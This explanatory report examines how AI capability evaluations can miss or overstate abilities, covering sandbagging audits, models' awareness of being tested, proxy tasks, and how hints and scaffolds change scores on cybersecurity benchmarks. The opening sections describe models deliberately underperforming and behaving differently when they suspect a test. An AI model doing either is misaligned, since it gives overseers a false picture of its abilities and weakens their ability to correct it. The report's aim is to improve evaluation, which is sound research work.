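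*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, with researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and the other had to identify the sandbaggers. The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

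Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for an upper bound, because the tester can take the higher score without knowing why the first one was lower. If the training taught the model something new, the higher score overstates its original ability, which is safe for an upper bound. But training on other tasks, or against refusals in general, did not recover the hidden ability.

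Fine-tuning is no longer the only method that works on such models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjust a component of a model's internal activity to match an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. An adjustment derived from school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge a model was withholding. However, the right adjustment depended on whether the experimenters had induced the sandbagging by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a tester who found sandbagging outside an experiment would not know its origin.

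These results are encouraging, but they come from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they picked up in training, and all the models in their final game came from a single base model. Clymer adds that a stress test can only show recovery up to a level the experimenters have already seen, so it can't reveal whether a model has further abilities that nobody has drawn out.

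Fine-tuning also depends on the demonstrations available. Human experts can write correct answers to known problems, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples of an attack humans haven't thought of. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, but it can only strengthen strategies the model tries, and a person or program still has to recognise a good result. Fine-tuning therefore supports an upper bound best where humans can already do the task or reliably check the results.

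Mahran (2026) argues mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if a capable model behaves exactly as a weaker one would, evaluators who look only at behaviour cannot tell them apart, however many questions they ask. A safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperates. Fine-tuning changes the model and so may remove the concealment, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

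Testers can also look for signs that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can work out a sandbagging strategy, whether its score falls suspiciously below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving harder ones. When Clymer wrote, models did not yet seem able to sandbag in a targeted way. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues judged that frontier models had many of the abilities needed for this, including some awareness of when they were being tested.

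### Awareness of being tested

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this awareness by showing models transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or from real use. Frontier models score well above chance. Even the four open-source models in the study score between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Models mention their suspicions much less often. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found an extremely low rate. It treats this rate as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

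The effect of test awareness is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models that control robots in simulation. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the gap, because an obvious hazard in a scene could make a model both suspect a test and act more carefully. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be the correct response, but it poured a liquid anyway because the operator had asked it to. Across all the models, *SayDo* found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes.

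*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which also disagree. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

Most of this research concerns how safely models are inclined to behave, rather than what they can do. Awareness of being tested undermines the result of a capability test only if it makes the model perform worse, and it might equally make the model try harder. So far, there is much less evidence that awareness has a large effect on capability scores than that models can recognise tests.

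This problem already affects tests of inclination. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a related problem with OpenAI's training against scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

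### Tasks that stand in for the real thing

Testers can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests checking whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failure on such a proxy task is evidence against the dangerous ability only if anyone who could do the real task could also do the proxy.

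Knowledge tests often meet this condition because they leave out most of the practical work, which is also why passing them proves little. According to a METR post (2026) on the novice trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices with access to o3 and similar models completed no more of the core laboratory work than novices without them.

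The trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the procedures. But participants worked in four-hour sessions, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only four hours of training in using AI. Four in ten participants with AI help never showed the models a picture of their work. A determined group would face fewer of these limits, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

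Failed technical tests can also give mixed evidence. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues treat such poor results as a strong indication that a model lacks key skills, because the ranges are simpler than a real company's network. But many failures in their hacking tests had little to do with hacking, such as when the model wasted time on slow commands, made errors in using its tools, or abandoned promising approaches. A human attacker working with the model could correct some of these problems, so the zeros are better evidence about the model working alone than about a person using it.

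A mismatch between test and use can also undermine safety results based on many trials. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts has shown a low rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could answer that question.

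### Conditions that change

A test measures what a model can do with the tools and methods available at the time. Later advances in scaffolding could make a harmless system dangerous, so *Safety Cases* (2024) asks for a large margin of safety from developers who argue that a system is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe. GPT-2, for example, is so far from that ability that the danger seems remote even with better scaffolding. A model that only just fails a dangerous task has no such margin, and its developer needs to test it again whenever elicitation methods improve.

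Retesting helps only a developer who can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, unless someone has stolen the weights. OpenAI can do neither with the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded. Its fine-tuning experiments of August 2025 therefore had to stand in for everything that anyone might later do with the model, which Clymer thinks a developer probably can't bound. Wallace and colleagues rely partly on a comparison instead. On most of their biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they argue that releasing it would add little to what attackers could already get. They acknowledge that if every developer reasons this way, a series of releases that each add little can carry open models past a dangerous level.

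The novice trial's results are also dated. Its participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. They did badly at molecular cloning partly because the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer specialised system that makes far fewer such errors. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training. Setting a limit for the models of late 2026 would require a new trial, which would need many more participants if completion rates stayed as low.

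## Hints and isolating the hard part of the problem

Testers often do part of a task before the model starts. They may show it only the function that contains a flaw, describe the flaw, or supply an input that makes the program crash. This makes a test cheaper and easier to score, but anyone using the model on new code would have to do that work first.

### A chain of steps

Dealing with an unknown security flaw takes at least four steps. Someone has to find the right place in the code, see what is wrong there, confirm that the problem is real, and use the discovery to write a patch or mount an attack. The chance of getting through the whole chain is

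P(whole) = P(find) × P(see, if found) × P(confirm, if seen) × P(use, if confirmed)

A model's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of completing each step once the earlier ones are done, so it can't be higher than any of those chances. A model that completes each of four steps 80% of the time completes the whole task 41% of the time. If the tester supplies the earlier steps, the score measures only the remaining ones and overstates how often the model would complete the whole task, unless the help misleads the model.

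*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) compared an easier setting with an end-to-end one on 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the easier setting, an agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, along with the crash log, and must write a patch. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the code and the means to build it. It must find a flaw, trigger a crash, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the program. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

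| Model | Patches a flaw it is given | Triggers a crash unaided | Completes the chain | Completes it for the testers' chosen flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

The three models scored within about four points of each other when they were given the flaw, but 28 points apart when they had to find one. The scores in the last column are much lower because the agents often found and fixed some other flaw. A company that wants safer software would count those fixes as successes, but a tester measuring whether a model could rediscover one particular flaw would not.

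Testing each step separately and multiplying the scores can understate how often a model completes the whole chain. Opus 4.6 crashed a program by itself 39.7% of the time and wrote a working patch for 84.1% of the flaws the testers had picked. Multiplying these gives 33%, but the measured rate for the whole chain was 38%, because Opus 4.6 wrote a working patch 95% of the time once it had crashed the program itself. The flaws that a model can find are probably easier to fix than the average flaw.

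### AISLE's test of isolated functions

A dispute over isolated tests began in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, and described flaws the model had found in widely used software. One had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and another in OpenBSD for 27. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports tests that gave small, cheap models the code containing these two flaws. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws.

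For FreeBSD, Fort extracted the one function that contained the flaw. In the prompt, Fort explained the function's purpose, pointed out that a certain value came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Eight models got one call each, without tools or code execution. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The larger gpt-oss-120b explained it in full, and Fort gave Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, an A-minus for a partial explanation. The other six missed essential parts, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, in which a number passes its maximum and starts again from its minimum.

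After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function when given the patched version. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Three of the models called the function vulnerable in all six of their runs, so their verdicts did not distinguish the two versions, though their explanations of the original flaw had been largely correct.

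Fort calls the models' performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because the tests supplied the function and often a hint. For the FreeBSD flaw, this upper bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit how well the models might do in such a scan. The OpenBSD result is more informative because only one model in eight gave the full explanation even with this help. But the models also had no tools and no way to check their ideas, so their scores are a lower bound on how often a full system with tools would detect these two flaws if given the same functions and hints. The scores are neither an upper nor a lower bound for an ordinary agent that has tools but must search the code itself.

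Fort's experiment is also smaller than its eight models make it look, because it covered only two flaws, both of which Anthropic had chosen to publicise. We can therefore infer little from it about the share of all flaws that small models can recognise.

Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model. This suits AISLE's business, since it sells such a system and has announced that it is joining Cohere, an AI developer. However, Fort published the transcripts, the false alarms and the main caveats, so readers can check the claim.

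### Whole files and single functions

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, measured the effect of isolation more directly. It gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, and then only the function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times, for 40 runs per condition.

| What the model reported as its main finding | Whole file | Single function |
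|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD: the right function and part of the mechanism | 2 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| OpenBSD: at least two of the flaw's three components | 1 of 40 | about 28 of 40 |
| OpenBSD: all three components | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Isolating the relevant code helped a great deal. Given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight runs, but each time it reported something else first. Given the function alone, it explained part of the mechanism every time. Even when a model fully described a flaw, it did not always reach the right verdict. In one of the four runs where all three components of the OpenBSD flaw were named, DeepSeek R1 concluded that the code was safe.

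Semgrep's FreeBSD results hardly support its summary that no model found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Given only the function and a plain prompt, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs. None of these runs earned Semgrep's top grade, which required more detail about the overflow. Fort counted any model that found the overflow as successful, so the two companies disagree partly about how complete an answer has to be.

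The whole-file failures are also weak evidence that the models lack the ability. According to Fort, Anthropic's search let the model form and test hypotheses, and then validated its findings. Semgrep's plain prompt made the task harder than it was in Anthropic's search.

Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it has a commercial interest in its recommendation to use conventional tools to pick out promising code before a model analyzes it. Semgrep (2026) also disclosed that several AI developers give it early access to their models, and that OpenAI had just announced it as the recipient of a cybersecurity grant.

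David and Gervais (2026), two researchers at University College London, tested a case in between in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the right file and read-only tools, but no description of the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos, and only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the intended flaw. The models found the FreeBSD flaw in four of nine attempts and the OpenBSD flaw in none. Kimi K2 failed all three FreeBSD attempts, although it had succeeded every time when Fort gave it the isolated function.

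The paper reports results for "Claude Opus 4.7", but the model identifier in its methods section belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The single success reported under that name is therefore probably better evidence about a year-old model than about Anthropic's best public model at the time. This doesn't affect the contrast for Kimi K2.

The three models also submitted a total of 53 candidate findings. Six matched the intended flaw, and a seventh matched a different flaw on the researchers' list. David and Gervais acknowledge that they did not test any clean files, so their results don't measure how often the models report flaws in clean code.

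### The arithmetic of false alarms

Fort's false alarms would matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose only one of a program's 10,000 functions is faulty, the model always recognises it, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm.

| False-alarm rate on sound functions | False alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (12 of 18) | about 6,670 | 1 in 6,700 | 1,670 hours |
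| 5% | 500 | 1 in 501 | 125 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 101 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 11 | under 3 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 2 | half an hour |

At the rate in Fort's test, someone would need about 42 working weeks to confirm one flaw. Even a model that correctly judged 99% of sound functions would produce a hundred false alarms for each real flaw it flagged.

The first row is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary code. A freshly patched function is an unusually hard negative case because the fix may be a single added check, which leaves in place nearly everything that made the original look dangerous. Most functions in a program look nothing like this, so a model should wrongly flag them less often. But all 18 of Fort's runs on patched code used the same function, and neither Semgrep nor David and Gervais measured the false-positive rate on ordinary code.

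Another of Fort's tests shows that a model's result on one negative case poorly predicts its result on another. The test used a short, well-known piece of code that looks vulnerable to a database attack but is not. gpt-oss-120b, the only model that was right about the patched FreeBSD function in every run, failed this test. gpt-oss-20b passed, although it had been wrong about the patched function every time.

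Asking the same model again removes only false alarms that occur by chance. Three of Fort's models flagged the patched code in every run, often with the same mistaken argument, so a majority vote among their answers would have confirmed the mistake. A better check needs new evidence, such as more of the surrounding code or an attempt to trigger the supposed crash.

Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread about the experiment, made similar objections. One contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with telling a needle from a single straw. Another noted that AISLE wanted the rest of the system to filter out false alarms but had not shown a system that could. This was a fair objection to the first experiment, and Fort soon published a second.

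### Can a scaffold supply the isolation?

Fort defended the first test by arguing that a good scaffold isolates code anyway, because it shows a cheap model every piece of the codebase in turn.

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner built on this idea. For each file, a model first writes a short security briefing, then looks for common kinds of memory errors in a second call. Over several more rounds, a model reviews each finding sceptically and can search the rest of the codebase for relevant text. Fort tested the scanner with six models on the original and patched versions of the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, running it three times per model on each version. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and wrongly reported it in one of 18 on the patched file.

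Three models took part in both of Fort's experiments, which allows a closer comparison.

| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B | Isolated function | File with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in the original | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Raised a false alarm on the patched version | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms. However, its false-alarm count covers only alarms about this particular flaw and excludes any other nonexistent problems it reported in the patched file.

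Fort then ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, about one per hundred files. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort published. All the experiments together cost less than $100.

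The test on one file is good evidence for Fort's main point, because the scanner handles each file separately and adding thousands of other files doesn't make the flaw any harder to see. But a tester who hands over a faulty function also reveals that there is something to find, whereas a scaffold has to sort real flaws from false alarms itself. The test doesn't show whether the known FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the 30 or 40 findings that Fort examined.

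The scanner also did much worse on other flaws. Fort tried it on 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. Fort published detailed results for the one it detected most reliably, which the six models found in only 11 of 18 runs. Some of the other flaws were not found by any model. The FreeBSD result therefore shows that a cheap scaffold can replace the tester's help for some flaws, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many.

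An outside researcher later ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a re-run made that finding less clear-cut. When results vary like this between runs, it is hard to rely on a few successes.

A scaffold can sometimes supply a more specific hint as well. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. With no guidance on what to look for, the agents earned a combined $9,700 in simulated rewards for finding flaws. Telling them the general category of weakness nearly doubled this to $18,705. There were fewer than 1,000 such categories, so a scaffold could try each one in turn without knowing the answer. But the extra runs would cost money, and each wrong category would be another chance to raise a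 false alarm.

### Measuring what a hint is worth

Some benchmarks give the same model the same tasks with different amounts of information. The difference between the scores measures how much the extra information helps, if the time, tools and definition of success stay the same.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a test of this kind from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. It gets more help at each level:

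- Level 0 provides only the code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0. At level 1 it succeeded on 9.4%, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the documentation for a later version of the test. The description added at level 1 multiplied its success rate by about 2.7, and the extra information at levels 2 and 3 raised it much further. GPT-4.1 probably didn't get its level 0 result by remembering published flaws, because it also succeeded on 3.5% (5 of 142) of the flaws disclosed after its training data ended.

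Level 0 is also biased, because an agent that finds a flaw other than the target usually gets no credit. The score therefore understates how often the agent finds anything useful. Wang and colleagues checked the inputs that crashed even the repaired programs and identified nine flaws that nobody had reported.

In *BountyBench*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents one of four levels of information: none, the category of weakness, the category plus the title of the original report, or the full report. With up to three attempts per task, the eight agents found flaws in 0% to 12.5% of tasks unaided and exploited them in 32.5% to 67.5% of tasks when given the full report. The hint also changed the agents' ranking. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model was best at finding flaws (12.5%), but an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at exploiting known ones (67.5%). Not all of the improvement came from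 the information, because the definition of success also changed. An unaided agent could succeed with any of the recorded flaws in a system, while an agent with the full report had to carry out a specified attack.

Guidance helped much less in an older test. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 tasks from professional hacking contests and broke each one into smaller questions that lead towards the answer. With this guidance, GPT-4o's success on the final question rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Across eight models, four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. But Claude's decline amounts to one task, and each model had a single attempt, so it could easily be chance. The step limits also differed with and without guidance. The results don't prove that the guidance hurt any model, but they give little support to the assumption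 that it always helps.

| Benchmark and model | Less information | More information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 13.5 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 84.1% | 2.2 |
| Cybench, GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 1.4 |
| CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 87.1% | 1.3 |
| Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 0.9 |

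No standard adjustment can convert a score with hints into a score without them, because the ratio of the two scores differs even between models on the same benchmark. Measuring how a model performs without hints requires testing it without them.

A description can also be incomplete or misleading. *CyberGym* uses descriptions that a model rewrote from the developers' notes. Wang and colleagues had experts check 150 of the retained tasks and found that six descriptions lacked the details needed to locate the flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) warns that a misleading description can send an agent after a different defect. On such tasks, the score with the hint is not a safe upper bound.

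Hints can also hide how much a new model has improved on its predecessor. When Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the flaw, it wrote a working patch 82.3% of the time, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so 84.1% of the time. On the full chain, the success rate nearly doubled, from 19.2% to 37.9%. The two models faced partly different sets of flaws, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two gains.

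CyberGym now has this problem at level 1, the level for which most developers publish scores. The security company depthfirst, in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, reports that the best scores were about 20% when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures come from faulty descriptions or scoring problems, so small differences near the top mean little. On Cybench, Mythos Preview solved every task on the first try without guidance, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), so hints can't raise its score.

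Newer tests also vary how much information an agent gets when attacking a running system. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an agent attacking a website may get only the site's address, the address and the vulnerable pages, or both of these plus the type of flaw on each page. Even the level with the least information usually includes some help. *ReproBench* (2026) points out that in most security benchmarks the testers have already built the vulnerable program and its environment. *ReproBench* makes that preparation part of the task.

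Other tests supply nearly all the steps in order to study the last one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe Anthropic's results on two of them. One gives the model a vulnerable version of the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It checks for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the process. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper behind this test, presents these abilities as a ladder to show where an agent gets stuck, and measures the effect of the scaffold separately.

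All the models that Anthropic discusses could trigger the flaws they were given. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any flaw in the standard scaffold. The second test, ExploitGym, supplies a description of each flaw and an input that demonstrates it. Within two hours, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%), while Opus 4.6 did so in 15 (just under 2%).

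Because the models were given the flaws, these percentages are upper bounds on how often they would both find and exploit the same flaws under the same limits. The percentages also help explain how Fort and Anthropic could reach such different conclusions from sound results. A small model can recognise a flaw as well as a large one and still be unable to exploit it. Fort's main experiment tested whether models could spot a flaw in a function they were given, and small models often could. Anthropic's tests started with flaws already identified and measured whether models could exploit them, and Mythos Preview did far better than the other models.

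## Scaffolds, tools and internet access

Unlike a hint, a scaffold doesn't do any of the task for the model, but it changes how the model can work. Without a scaffold, a model reads a prompt and writes one reply. It can't run a program to check its guess, and it has no record of earlier attempts to build on.

A scaffold can give a model tools, memory, retries and checking. It runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. It also records what the model has tried, which matters when a task is too long to handle in one go. If a step fails, the model can correct it or start again. Checking shows which attempt worked, and without it retries lose most of their value.

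A determined user can choose among scaffolds. If *r*(*s*) is the model's success rate with scaffold *s*, the best rate the user can reach is

max *r*(*s*) ≥ *r*(no scaffold)

because the user can always go back to the bare model. The bare-model score is therefore a lower bound on what this user can achieve, provided the user can tell which setup works best and can pay for it. The argument doesn't cover people who must use whatever scaffold comes with a product, which may be worse than none.

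### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta, which develops the Llama models, published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in short programs. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without first writing out any reasoning.

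The Project Naptime scaffold let the model reason at length over up to 16 steps. It provided a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger for running the program under test. When the model reported success, the scaffold automatically checked whether the program had crashed or produced the required output.

The top score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, but the old score came from a single try and the new one from ten or more. Results for GPT-4 Turbo separate the effect of the extra tries from that of the other changes.

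| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 try | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The scaffold helped far more than the extra tries on buffer overflows, but on memory corruption it barely helped on a single try. Much of the improvement there over the original score of 0.16 came from detecting crashes more reliably. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored no better with Naptime than without it on one try (0.26 against 0.28), but much better over twenty (0.60 against 0.35). How much a scaffold seems to help can therefore depend on how many tries the tester counts.

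Glazunov and Brand also found that many of the memory-corruption programs had an unintended weakness that almost any unusual input would trigger. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The automatic check had correctly confirmed the crashes, but causing one didn't always require the skill the test was meant to measure.

Smaller models struggled with the many tools in the Naptime scaffold. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 on buffer overflows after twenty tries. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, raised its score to as much as 0.72. The first score had greatly underestimated the model, even with a good scaffold.

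Like the tests on isolated functions, these scores don't measure whether a model can find which part of the code to examine, as Glazunov and Brand acknowledged. Project Naptime later became Big Sleep, which, according to Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its developers to fix it before release. This shows that the approach can work on real software, but one discovery isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

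### The Booz Allen index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks nine American and nine Chinese models as attackers, deliberately without scaffolds. Each model controlled a real computer and issued commands one at a time. The consulting firm's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores:

- The vulnerability score measures whether the model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. One test has a planted flaw in a small program, and the other has a real, previously unknown flaw in a large library.
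- The attack score measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an attack on a defended company-style network, with and without a stolen login. The last stage is full administrator control. Booz Allen relied on network logs to verify what each model had done.

Claude Mythos came first with 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5. Four models took full control of the network, but only Mythos did so without a stolen login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 and got no further than initial access.

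Booz Allen also paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness and reports that the combination "rivaled" Mythos. Constantin (2026) goes further in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, writing that the 15th-ranked model matched the leader. Booz Allen doesn't describe the harness or report a score or the number of runs for this test. It also doesn't specify the version of Sonnet, although Sonnet 5 is the only one in its ranking.

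The claim may cover only the network attack. Sonnet 5 scored 0 on vulnerability and 27 on attack. If the harness raised Sonnet 5's attack score to Mythos's 86 but left its vulnerability score at 0, its index would be 43, which is fourth place and far below 80.

Even so, the result shows that a bare-model score can be a poor measure of danger. Sonnet's 13 was a valid but very loose lower bound on what an attacker could do with it. The result doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, because only Sonnet had the harness. Some of Sonnet's improvement may have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen notes that a model that refuses an attack in one setting may carry it out when given hacking tools or a different framing.

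Booz Allen concludes that fully capable combinations of model and harness probably exist already, but acknowledges that it doesn't know what open-weight or Chinese models could do with optimised harnesses. The conclusion is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it launched a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers along with the report (Booz Allen, 2026). It could publish the scores and the number of runs without giving attackers the harness.

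By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where the firm lacked special access, so their results are not evidence that they lack the ability. The index still tests models without scaffolds, which may matter more as attackers improve theirs. Anthropic expects that the most dangerous attackers will come to stand out more for the scaffolding they build than for the techniques they ask a model for.

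### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

Most comparisons of scaffolds change several things at once. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tried to isolate the scaffold's effect by running five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions, three times each. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress. The third makes the model write a full plan before it starts.

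The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. However, ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. Opus did clearly better with both of the other scaffolds, so the difference in tools may explain much of the gap.

A software fault also stopped nearly a fifth of Opus's runs with the planner, actor and rater, and the 84% score excludes those runs. The score would be about 70% if they had all failed and about 87% if they had all succeeded, so the gain over ReAct was between 14 and 31 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the fault didn't affect, scored 75% with the same scaffold, so we can't tell which model did better with it. With ReAct, Gemini led by 69% to 56%.

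The clearest case of a scaffold lowering a model's score is that of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models. On the easier questions, it scored only 22.6% when it had to write a full plan first, about half its score with its best scaffold. It did clearly better with the planner, actor and rater scaffold, which had the same tools, so the structure of the plan-first scaffold seems to have caused the low score. A tester who used only that scaffold would have badly underestimated Haiku.

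Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points, so there is no standard correction for the choice of scaffold. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode. A model that already plans internally might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so these gaps may be larger than users of reasoning models would see.

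Unequal tuning effort can also bias comparisons between models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. All the horizons may be valid lower bounds, but some are tighter than others, and part of the difference between two models' horizons may reflect how much tuning METR did for each.

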